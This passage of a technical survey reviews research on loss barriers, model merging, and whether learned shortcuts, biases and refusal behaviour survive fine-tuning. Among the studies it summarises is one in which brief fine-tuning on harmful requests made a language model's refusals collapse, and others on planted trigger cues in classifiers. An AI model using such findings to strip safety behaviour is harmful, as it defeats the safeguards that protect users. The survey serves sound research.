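*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied learned matching to publicly released models with up to 7 billion weights. It kept the orders that weight matching had found and learned the rotations, overall scales and transformations inside attention heads. "Dual" learned matching adjusts both networks at once instead of holding one fixed. The table gives the height of each barrier above the average loss of the two ends. Losses are on ImageNet for the vision transformers and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models.

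| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFaceFW 1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
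| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier, and raised it for two of the Pythia models. Dual learned matching lowered the barrier in every pair. The two ViT-Large networks, for instance, classified 86% and 83% of images correctly. Accuracy stayed at or above 69% everywhere on the aligned line between them, compared with about 0.1% at the worst points of the unaligned line. Their training had also differed, because one had first trained on a much larger set of images.

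Li and Shen also proved that adjusting both networks gives no more freedom than adjusting one. Any line the dual method finds corresponds to a line with the same losses on which only the second network changes. Yet in a like-for-like comparison on Pythia-1B, adjusting both networks left a barrier of 0.23, while adjusting one left 0.28. The dual method must therefore do better because its search is easier. As with curved paths, a better search might lower the published barrier further.

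The result for OLMo-7B is hard to interpret. Alignment removed most of its barrier, but perplexity, the exponential of the loss, still rose from about 11 at the ends of the path between the two networks to 52 in the middle. Size doesn't explain the remaining barrier, because Pythia-6.9B is almost as large and has a barrier of 0.18. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may matter, but did not test these explanations. The two Pythia networks of each size did train on similar data, the same collection of text with and without duplicates. The search for OLMo's alignment also used a lower learning rate than Pythia-6.9B's for the same 20,000 steps, so it may have stopped further from the best alignment.

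### What the WikiText figures leave out

Pythia's designers trained it on a much broader collection of text than WikiText, which Li and Shen used both to learn the alignment and, with separate articles, to measure the barrier. On the aligned line between the two Pythia-1B networks, perplexity starts at 17.7, falls to 13.0 a tenth of the way along, rises to 22.3 in the middle and then follows much the same course in reverse. The dips probably arise because the learned transformations adapt the blended networks to WikiText, which they cannot do at the ends, where the function is fixed. From the first dip to the middle, the loss rises by 0.54, more than twice the published barrier. A network already in the dip would undergo that larger rise in loss if it continued along the line.

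The blends also lost abilities that WikiText hardly tests. The original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of the science questions in SciQ correctly, and the aligned blend answered 64.4%. On the easier part of ARC, which also tests science, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. A path can therefore have a low barrier by one measure and still damage many of the network's other computations. Li and Shen expect more training of the alignment to help but leave that to future work.

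Replacing LayerNorm weakens the link to the original networks a little further. Pythia, OLMo and the vision transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the residual coordinates before rescaling them. Most rotations would change that average, so the method first replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm and moves the subtraction into nearby weights. The networks at the ends of the line still compute the original functions, but those between them generally belong to the rewritten design. Strictly speaking, the line therefore limits the path barrier in that design rather than in the one used in training. The HuggingFaceFW models already use RMSNorm, and the barrier between them is only 0.55 even though they trained on different collections of text.

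### Better accuracy near the ends of an aligned line

On the straight line between two aligned image classifiers, loss usually peaks near the middle, but accuracy can improve slightly near the ends. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) documented this with 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16 times their usual width. Moving a network a tenth of the way toward its aligned partner raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without alignment, the same move lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain was larger earlier in training, at 0.73 points after 60 of 250 passes through the data.

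The predictions give little support for the idea that the shifted network picks up some of its partner's computations. The shifted network gave the original network's answer on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images and the original's second choice on most of the rest. It corrected about 60 of the original's mistakes. The partner's answer agreed with about 41 of those corrections, and an unrelated third network's answer agreed with 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner supplies a useful direction that sharpens the original's decisions. If so, better performance at the start of an aligned path is not evidence that the old circuits are disappearing. The experiments measured accuracy on new images, which can improve while training loss gets worse.

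### When only one network contains the circuit

The straight-line barrier between those two models fell from 4.60 to 0.23 after alignment, so most of it came from how their weights represent a function rather than from a difference in what they compute. A high barrier between two unaligned networks, one with a circuit and one without, is therefore very weak evidence that the circuit is protected.

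Low barriers after alignment are weaker evidence against protection than they seem, because the aligned networks may contain the same circuits. Researchers mostly align networks that learned the same task about equally well, and alignment pairs parts that have similar functions. If both networks contain a costly circuit, the low-loss line between them only connects two networks that have it. The line would be a way to remove the circuit only if it led to a network without it, and none of these studies checked for such a network. Showing that barriers remain between networks with different mechanisms would take separate evidence.

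Even after alignment, the straight line between two networks can cross a loss barrier that a curved path avoids. Suppose two networks match except for three weights. In the first network, two consecutive weights, $g=h=1$, add $gh=1$ to the output, and a third weight, $c=-1$, cancels it. In the second network, all three are zero. If the loss is $(gh+c)^2$, both networks have zero loss, and a small weight penalty makes the second one better, so the circuit in the first is costly. Halfway along the straight line, $gh=0.25$ and $c=-0.5$, so the loss without the penalty is 0.0625. But if the weights follow $g=h=\sqrt{s}$ and $c=-s$ as $s$ shrinks from 1 to 0, that loss stays at zero while the penalty falls steadily.

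Like the searches for curved paths, alignment starts with both finished networks, which are not available during training. Even a low-loss path to a circuit-free network would therefore show only that $P$ is small, not that training would find the path.

### The three questions for aligned networks

None of these studies singled out a circuit or measured what it added to the training loss. The two Pythia-1B networks differ by only about 0.003 in WikiText loss, so neither is clearly worse. The weight penalty also complicates the comparison, because the transformations inside attention heads can change the size of the weights, although reordering and rotation do not. An aligned network may therefore have a different training loss from the original even though it computes the same function.

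For most of these pairs, the high barrier is on the straight line between the unaligned networks, but not on every route. Subject to the reservation about LayerNorm, the Pythia-1B networks have a route along which WikiText loss rises by about 0.23, compared with 4.60 on the unaligned straight line. OLMo-7B's 1.53 is only the lowest peak that one search found, and Li and Shen did not try curved paths. Any of the large models could still have a smaller barrier on every route.

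Only the splitting experiment followed networks as they trained, so it is the only one relevant to removal by ordinary training. Once the two copies had shared enough training, training them on different data orders no longer produced a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. Both copies could have kept a circuit that formed before the split, but both could also have lost it. Frankle and colleagues tracked the networks' performance, not their circuits, so the experiment doesn't show how long removal would take.

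## Large language models that stay in one basin during fine-tuning

Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a partly trained network could train separately and stay joined by a straight low-loss line. Developers of language models split training in a similar way on a much larger scale. They pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then start many shorter fine-tuning runs from its weights, for example to make it a chat assistant or better at math.

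Large language models often stay in one basin during fine-tuning, meaning a region of weight space where loss stays low along straight lines between trained networks. If removing a circuit required the model to leave its basin, the circuit would survive this training. But fine-tuning changes models' behavior a great deal, so such changes may not require crossing a loss barrier.

### How much random change a language model tolerates

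Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They replaced the weights $\theta$ with $\theta+\alpha\delta$, where $\delta$ holds an independent random number with variance 1 for each weight and $\alpha$ sets the typical size of the change. They then tested the models on general knowledge, math and programming, and on whether they refused harmful requests.

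In Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge and math scores did not change up to $\alpha=0.0015$. The programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at $\alpha=0.003$ and 0.45 at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin, and it was wider in larger models. The 0.5-billion-weight model had almost no basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

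These basins are flat in test scores but not in training loss, because a model can become less confident in a right answer, which raises the loss, and still get it right. When the researchers measured likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth, with no sharp edge. In a small GPT-2 model, the loss on web text rose from 3.05 to 3.07 at $\alpha=0.005$, to 3.68 at 0.02 and to 7.41 at 0.035.

The team also used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along that direction, even the smallest move they plotted destroyed every ability they tested.

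### Why a short distance is weak evidence

Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251, which is the length of a random move that changes each of 7 billion weights by about 0.003. They compared it with the distances that separate various models:

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after fine-tuning on harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.071 |
| Same, on general instructions (Alpaca), learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
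| Same, on general instructions, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its official "1M" version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from it | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

The researchers concluded that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although by their own figures the reasoning model lies outside it.

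A fine-tuned model well inside this radius may still be somewhere the random probes never reached. A random move of length 251 is spread over 7 billion directions, so it covers only about 0.003 in any one of them. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved the weights 3.14 in a single direction, about a thousand times as far. In the GPT-2 model, fine-tuning on math raised the loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.39, while random noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far raised it only to 3.07. When Qwen2.5-7B's weights were moved in the direction of the harmful fine-tuning, its refusals collapsed quickly while its other abilities survived.

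The weights apparently stayed close because the learning rate was low. When the learning rate for the general instructions was about 3.3 times as high, the weights ended more than 12 times as far away. The short distance therefore doesn't suggest that a loss barrier stopped them.

Small moves can also remove circuits. Suppose a neuron has 4,000 incoming weights with a typical size of 0.02. Setting them all to zero moves the model by the length of that weight vector, about 1.3, which is less than half the distance covered in the second run on general instructions.

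### Pretraining as a river in a valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, studied a schedule that keeps the learning rate high for most of pretraining and then lowers it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the stable phase and sharply during the decay. To explain this, they picture the loss landscape as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping river at the bottom. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss up, but it also moves them downstream faster. The decay lets them settle near the river.

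*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a two-weight version of this landscape,

$$\ell(x,y)=c(y)+\tfrac12\,a(y)\,x^2,$$

where $y$ is the position along the river, $c(y)$ the height of the river and $a(y)$ the steepness of the walls. Take $c(y)=0.05-0.01y$ and $a=1$, start at $x=y=0$, and add noise with variance 1 to the slope in $x$ at each step.

1. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the weights have moved downstream by 1. The average loss is 0.066, of which 0.026 comes from bouncing.
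2. At a learning rate of 0.01, they have moved only 0.1 in the same time. The average loss is lower, at 0.052, because the weights bounce less.
3. If the faster run now drops its learning rate to 0.01 for another 300 steps, its loss falls to 0.042. The slower run, after the same total number of steps, is still at 0.051.

The run with the worse loss had therefore made more lasting progress. Wen and colleagues proved the general pattern for valleys with a straight river, under some further conditions on the loss, and conjecture that it also holds for winding rivers. Progress along the river grows with the sum of the learning rates, while the extra loss from bouncing is roughly proportional to the current rate. The weights can therefore change a lot during the stable phase while the loss stays nearly flat, and the later drop in loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network has crossed a barrier.

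To test whether the loss landscape resembles a valley, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and computed the loss along straight lines between checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped between the checkpoints, as it would between opposite walls of a valley. With a decaying rate, it fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, so there was no loss barrier in either case.

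*Through the River* (2025) reports that several groups have arrived at similar pictures of the loss landscape. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) used the river-valley model to predict how momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, allows higher learning rates and faster progress along the river. Its experiments on synthetic functions and language-model pretraining confirmed these predictions.

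Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley's shape comes from some text being more predictable than other text. In a toy language, their model learns which names are common in each city. At the best parameter setting, the total curvature for one city is $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. If two names are equally common, the curvature is 0.5. If one name has a 99% share, the curvature is about 0.02, which is 25 times lower. Circuits that handle nearly certain predictions may therefore lie along flat directions, so training could take a long time to change them even without a barrier.

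### Small ridges and the learning rate

The river in this theory always slopes downhill, so it has no ridges across it. Suppose instead that the river in the two-weight example has a ridge 0.05 high, and that noise with variance 1 also acts along it. The effective temperature, in the same units as the loss, is then about half the learning rate. By the waiting-time law from the first section, the exponential factor in the waiting time to cross the ridge is about 2.7 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 22,000 at 0.01. Each step is also ten times larger at the higher rate, and larger steps can jump over a narrow ridge.

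A high learning rate could therefore remove a circuit that sits behind a small ridge, while decaying the learning rate early could preserve it. Fine-tuning generally uses lower learning rates than pretraining, so small ridges could protect circuits better there. The GPT-2 lines don't test this because they crossed no ridges at either learning rate.

Noise could also have the opposite effect. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) mentions a conjecture that the valley walls get steeper as the loss falls. If so, noise would push the weights back up the valley, toward higher loss, as in the entropic barriers between image classifiers, and lowering the learning rate would let them continue down.

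### Straight lines between models with the same parent

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with classifiers trained from scratch. They found no drop in performance along the straight line between two fine-tuned networks, but there was a barrier between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights.

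The fine-tuned networks were usually much closer together than the networks trained from scratch. On clip-art images, for example, the distance was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, so closeness alone probably doesn't explain the missing barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned networks had much more similar internal features.

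For language models, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor behind strong mode connectivity. But a shared start is not always enough. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT, an older language model, that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuning runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer. The resulting models fell into two clusters that relied on different cues, and the loss on new examples was much higher along straight lines between models in different clusters than between models in the same cluster.

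On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, models near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted into the other one as training continued, while those near the center settled more firmly into their own. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the clusters are separate local minima that trap training, but loss barriers on straight lines between models cannot establish that. These runs are still closer to a case of protection than two equally good models with similar circuits would be, because the clusters differ in how they reach an answer.

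### Blending an instruction model with a reasoning model

Models with very different behavior can also blend well. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (January 2026), Yang, Si and colleagues paired models that answer briefly with models that first write out a long chain of reasoning. They averaged each pair's weights in different proportions and tested the blends on five sets of math problems.

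| Share of the reasoning model | Qwen3-4B pair: accuracy | Qwen3-4B pair: answers with explicit reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair: accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair: answers with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 85.3% | 64% | 57.6% | 18% |
| 70% | 89.9% | 100% | 66.2% | 79% |
| 100% | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |

Overall accuracy never dropped below the weaker model's. Explicit reasoning appeared much more abruptly, going from none of Qwen3-4B's answers to all of them as the reasoning model's share of the weights rose from 30% to 70%. A small, smooth change in the weights can therefore switch a noticeable behavior on or off.

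In Chen's table, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair lies 359 apart, outside the estimated basin. The blends still worked, so the basin's estimated radius doesn't mark the start of a barrier in this direction.

Yang and colleagues also inferred that each pair lies in one basin because the weights of corresponding layers point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But at a similarity of 0.99, the difference between the weights can still be about 14% as long as the weights themselves, and the transformers in the previous section had barriers even when they were nearly aligned. The accuracy of the blends is better evidence, though it was measured only on math, and training loss could rise without reducing it.

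### Persistence or easy change

These results fit two quite different accounts of what happens to a costly circuit. In one, the circuit forms during pretraining, and every better setting of the weights without it lies outside the basin. Each fine-tuned model would then inherit the circuit, and training that stays in the basin would never remove it. Loss could stay low along the lines between the fine-tuned models because they all share the circuit, as with aligned networks.

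Alternatively, the basin may contain many settings without the circuit. If the loss never rises along straight lines in the basin, fine-tuning can reach any better setting there without crossing a barrier. The circuit then persists only if removing it would not lower the loss or if training stops too soon. Such settings are plausible because behavior can change greatly when the weights move only a little. Turning Qwen2.5-7B's base model into a chat model moved its weights by only 26, and Chen and colleagues describe base models as completely unable to hold a conversation.

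But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without removing any circuit. It may add a small switch that selects between computations the model already has, which would explain why explicit reasoning appears so abruptly in the blends. The old computation could remain in the weights and still be usable. A test to distinguish the two explanations would need a circuit with a known cost and a better setting of the weights without it. It would then search for low-loss paths between the two settings on the fine-tuning data.

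### What a slice through billions of dimensions can hide

All these landscape pictures plot the loss or a test score along only one or two directions. Along a random direction, the curvature is roughly the average over all directions. Suppose 99% of a model's 7 billion directions curve upward and 1% curve downward by the same amount. A plot along a random direction would then show about 98% of the full upward curvature and look like the bottom of a bowl, even though 70 million independent directions curve downward.

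Chen and colleagues accept that pretrained models are not true local minima and that directions of lower loss exist, but a random direction is almost at right angles to them. Their statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B's refusals found, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions form a basin. The test does not rule out rare directions that don't, and these matter more here because gradient descent follows directions that lower the loss.

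Slices can miss barriers as well as downhill paths. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that random two-dimensional slices tend to make a landscape seem to have fewer separate minima than it does. A bump on a slice is real, but there may be a path around it, as there may be for a bump on a straight line between two networks.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) warns that comparing sharpness between models on one-dimensional plots can mislead. For example, noise of a fixed size is a smaller relative change in a model with larger weights, so that model's basin may look wider for reasons unrelated to its circuits. The wider basins seen in larger models are therefore weak evidence that their circuits are better protected.

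### Cost, routes and removal in language models

None of these studies measured how much a particular circuit adds to the training loss. Fine-tuning also changes the loss being minimized, so a circuit's effect on it can change. A refusal circuit, for example, may lower the loss on safety training data but raise it on data that rewards harmful answers.

It is also unknown whether a barrier blocks every path between two models. The GPT-2 checkpoints had no barrier even on the straight line between them. Some BERT models did have a barrier on that line, but Juneja and colleagues did not search for curved paths around it. The blended reasoning models stayed accurate along the whole line, so a high barrier is unlikely on math problems but possible on other text.

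Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests for only 10 steps, and its refusals collapsed rapidly along the resulting direction in weight space. If a loss barrier protected the refusals, it was too low to preserve them against the new data. However, the experiment measured the model's answers, so the refusal circuit may have survived while the model learned to start with "Sure, here is". In the BERT runs, the models near the center of a cluster kept their way of answering until training ended, but longer training or a higher learning rate might have moved them.

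## Classifiers that keep a shortcut or a backdoor after fine-tuning

Evidence from fine-tuned language models doesn't clearly show whether loss barriers protect circuits, partly because nobody knows beforehand which circuits the models contain. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, avoided this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data of small image classifiers. The classifiers still used the shortcut after fine-tuning on pictures without it, but this doesn't show that it was protected, because training on such pictures creates no pressure to remove it. In the experiment closest to a fair test, the pictures used for fine-tuning contained the shortcut, but it no longer indicated the right answer. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the classifiers' reliance on it.

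### A box that gives away the answer

The shortcuts are cues, which are features added to a picture that correlate with its correct label. For CIFAR-10, Lubana and colleagues used a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depends on the picture's class. For CIFAR-100, the box's color and position together identify the class. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from a matching class. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, and these cues are simpler than the objects in the pictures.

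In the 60% version of a dataset, 60% of the training pictures in each class had the correct cue and the rest had no cue, so the cue could only help during this training.

To find out what a trained network responded to, the researchers changed one attribute of the test pictures at a time. They removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and replaced the picture behind it. A network $f$ is invariant to such a change if its average loss stays the same:

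$$L(f;D)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,L\big(f;A_\alpha(D)\big),$$

where $D$ is the original test data and $A_\alpha$ sets the attribute to a random value $\alpha$. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. The definition concerns only behavior. If a network still contains a circuit for the box, but the circuit no longer affects the answer, the network counts as similar to one that never had it.

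### Curved paths from the box to the object

Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with cues and others on ordinary pictures. They found curved paths between the two kinds of network along which performance on a chosen dataset stayed high, as the theorems about wide networks would suggest. On the pictures with cues, a network can therefore switch from relying on the box to relying on the object without a large rise in loss. But a path found by measuring performance on one kind of picture did not keep performance steady on the other kinds.

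Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. This is hard to interpret, because barriers can also remain after reordering when classifiers of ordinary width learned from the same data. But Lubana and colleagues proved that a difference in cues is enough to cause a barrier in a simplified setting, where the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and averages their outputs.

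Suppose that for some input, the first neuron outputs 1 in network A but 0 in network B, where its weighted input is −1. The second neuron does the opposite. Both networks give the same answer, but halfway along the line between them, both neurons have a weighted input of 0 and therefore output 0. The loss can stay at zero along the whole line only if matched neurons are active on the same inputs. According to the proof, networks that detect features of different complexity have neurons that are active on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering of the neurons can match them.

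The paper conjectures that if no low-loss straight line connects two networks, even after alignment, they must rely on different features. It proves the converse, that networks relying on different features have no such line between them. The converse is more relevant to protection because it implies a loss barrier on the straight line from a network that uses the cue to one that doesn't, though curved paths may remain open.

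### Fine-tuning on pictures without the box

In the main comparison, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, some with cues, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 more without cues. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates.

| Training on the 2,500 pictures | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box kept, picture replaced |
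|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate (0.01) | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| All layers, small learning rate (0.001) | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| New last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| New network from scratch | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

A network that used only the box would be right about 10% of the time with a random box and always right when only the picture changes. After fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network was much closer to this pattern than to that of a network that ignores the box. If it follows the box in a fixed share of cases and otherwise judges by the object, its 83.4% accuracy when only the picture changes implies a share of about 82%. That share would give 22% accuracy with a random box, close to the measured 23.6%.

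Fine-tuning had a different effect on networks whose original training pictures all had box cues. These networks' answers did not depend on the objects, so they had to learn a new way of answering for pictures without the boxes. Their behavior on the tests changed even at a small learning rate, and a loss barrier appeared on the straight line between their old and new weights. Ordinary fine-tuning had still reached the new weights by another route.

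### Why cue-free pictures put no price on the cue

A circuit for the box has nothing to respond to when a picture has no box. Suppose a network's output is $u+sc$, where $u$ comes from the object and $s$ is the strength of the shortcut. Let $c$ be 1 or −1 for a box that points to one of two answers, and 0 for no box. With squared error and a correct output $y$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is the average of

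$$2\,(u+sc-y)\,c .$$

If no training picture has a box, $c$ and the slope are always zero, so the shortcut keeps its full strength however long training lasts. Minibatch noise doesn't change $s$ either, because the noise comes from the same pictures.

Now suppose that half of the pictures have a box that points to either answer at random, and that $u$ is already correct. The shortcut then adds $s^2/2$ to the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies $s$ by 0.9 at every step, so less than 1% of the shortcut remains after 44 steps. The landscape has no barrier in either case, and whether the shortcut survives depends only on whether it raises the loss on the training data.

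A circuit behind a true barrier, like the one in the one-weight landscape, would survive even if it raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. To tell the two explanations apart, the fine-tuning data need to include examples where the shortcut's cue points to the wrong label. If the shortcut then disappears, no barrier was high enough to preserve it. If it persists after the loss has settled, a barrier becomes a serious possibility, though slow training across a flat region of the loss would still need to be ruled out.

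The box circuit's survival in Lubana and colleagues' networks is therefore not evidence of a barrier. A random box reduces accuracy from 75.7% to 23.6%, so the circuit would have raised the loss if fine-tuning had included pictures with random boxes. But their plain fine-tuning always used data without cues.

### When the cue is present but no longer predicts the answer

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained ResNet-18 networks on the modified dataset and adapted them to other image tasks. They varied whether the square was present during fine-tuning, then measured how often adding it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

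When the new task's training pictures had no squares, sensitivity to the square carried over even when all layers were trained, and most strongly when only the last layer was. The researchers then added squares to the new training pictures evenly across classes, so that a square did not predict the class. Fine-tuning all layers on these pictures removed the inherited sensitivity, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it.

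A loss barrier cannot explain why last-layer training fails. With the other layers fixed, the output scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, and the usual classification loss is convex in the weights, so it has no bad local minima. The sensitivity to the square must persist either because the last layer cannot separate the square from the useful features that earlier layers have mixed it with, or because training stops before the loss converges. A shortcut can thus survive further training on adverse data even when there are no barriers.

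The success of fine-tuning all layers is the best evidence here that ordinary fine-tuning can remove a shortcut once the shortcut raises the loss. It doesn't prove that the path barrier was zero, since noisy steps of finite size can cross a low barrier. The network also started at a point that was not a minimum for the new task, which may make removal easier than it would be for a network that had settled with the shortcut in place. The researchers measured only the network's answers, so a disconnected remnant of the circuit could still be in the weights.

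Salman and colleagues found the same persistence with features that occurred naturally in the pictures. In one experiment, people appeared in the original data with dogs but not with cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the networks were still highly sensitive to whether a person was present. In another, networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained sensitive to round yellow shapes, which ImageNet associates with tennis balls, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to them. In both experiments, the new data created little or no pressure to remove the association.

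Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, changed the fine-tuning data in steps. They fine-tuned all layers of pretrained networks on 1,024 photographs of faces to detect features such as bags under the eyes. In the starting version of the data, half of the photographs showed women, but women made up only 20% of the people labeled as having eye bags. The most accurate network's false positive rate for eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women.

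Raising women's share of the label to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without lowering the overall measure of accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and that measure fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. Sex still predicted the label in these data, but less well, so even a modest weakening of the cue can greatly reduce a network's reliance on it. But part of the original gap came from the fine-tuning data rather than pretraining, so the drop doesn't measure how much of an inherited circuit disappeared.

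In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky isolated the effect of pretraining. They trained one network to tell men from women and others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned them all to detect 11 facial features. On seven features, the first network ended up no more biased than the others. Its extra bias disappeared with about 512 fine-tuning pictures on earrings and about 4,096 on eye bags. If a high loss barrier had protected the bias, ordinary training would probably not have removed the difference this way, although the larger datasets may also have allowed more training steps.

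Wang and Russakovsky attribute the persistence in Salman and colleagues' work to frozen layers. That explains why the square kept its effect when it appeared evenly across classes. But networks also remained sensitive to the square after all their layers had trained on pictures without squares, which frozen layers don't explain. The simpler explanation there is that training without squares put no pressure on the networks to lose that sensitivity.

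### A fine-tuning method that builds a barrier behind itself

Lubana and colleagues developed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to make a network give up its cue. It starts from the cue-using weights $\theta_C$ and trains new weights $\theta$ to minimize a sum of three terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_t\big|\,1-L_{\mathrm{cue}}(\gamma(t))\,\big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar r^{\,\mathrm{cue}}_k-\bar r^{\,\mathrm{clean}}_k\big\rVert^2 .$$

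The first term is the ordinary loss on the 2,500 pictures without cues. The second, the barrier term, picks a random point $\gamma(t)$ on the straight line between $\theta$ and $\theta_C$, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss on cue pictures at that point towards 1. Without a target value, training could keep raising that loss indefinitely. The third, the invariance term, penalizes the difference, for each of the $K$ classes, between the second-to-last layer's average output on pictures with cues, $\bar r^{\,\mathrm{cue}}_k$, and its average output on pictures without them.

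On CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data, CBFT reached 74.1% accuracy without the box and 73.4% with a random box. When the picture changed and the box stayed, the network's answer matched the box only 8.75% of the time, which is about chance. After 20 passes through the data, the network had almost stopped using the box.

CBFT differs from plain fine-tuning in more than its barrier term, because it also trains on pictures with cues and penalizes the model for responding to them. Removing the barrier term therefore helps isolate its effect, since this leaves ordinary fine-tuning plus the penalty, with nothing that drives the weights away from the old basin. The table shows results for each dataset with 60% cue data.

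| Dataset | Method | No cue | Random cue | Cue kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| | CBFT without the barrier term | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| | Full CBFT | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain fine-tuning | 44.4% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| | CBFT without the barrier term | 44.7% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
| | Full CBFT | 42.7% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
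| Dominoes | Plain fine-tuning | 77.4% | 43.8% | 56.1% |
| | CBFT without the barrier term | 77.1% | 63.2% | 32.7% |
| | Full CBFT | 72.0% | 67.5% | 9.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone removed most of the reliance on the box without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, it achieved very little. A barrier could explain that, but so could a weakness in the penalty. If a network maps the box for a class and the objects of that class to the same internal pattern, the averages already agree, so the invariance term is zero and the network can keep using the box. With 100 classes, a set of 2,500 pictures also has only about 25 per class, which makes the averages noisy.

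The barrier term supplies the missing pressure by raising the loss on cue pictures at weights partway back to the old ones. Training can do this by making the box less useful at those weights, but sometimes it went too far. Without the invariance term, a network trained on Dominoes with 80% cue data learned to answer against the cue, so it scored only 20.1% on pictures with the correct cue, compared with 71.3% on pictures without one.

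Lubana and colleagues see CBFT's success as support for their conjecture about straight lines. It also bears on protection, as another example of a barrier that did not stop training. CBFT created the barrier itself, and training started on one side and finished on the other. The loss on cue pictures may have risen along the way, since CBFT was minimizing a different sum.

### What a large learning rate removes

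A large learning rate also broke the reliance on the cue. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images without the box cue. With small and medium learning rates, loss on images with the cue stayed low along the straight line between the old and new weights, much as fine-tuned language models often share a loss basin with their parent model. With a large rate, a barrier appeared on that line, and the networks became clearly invariant to the box.

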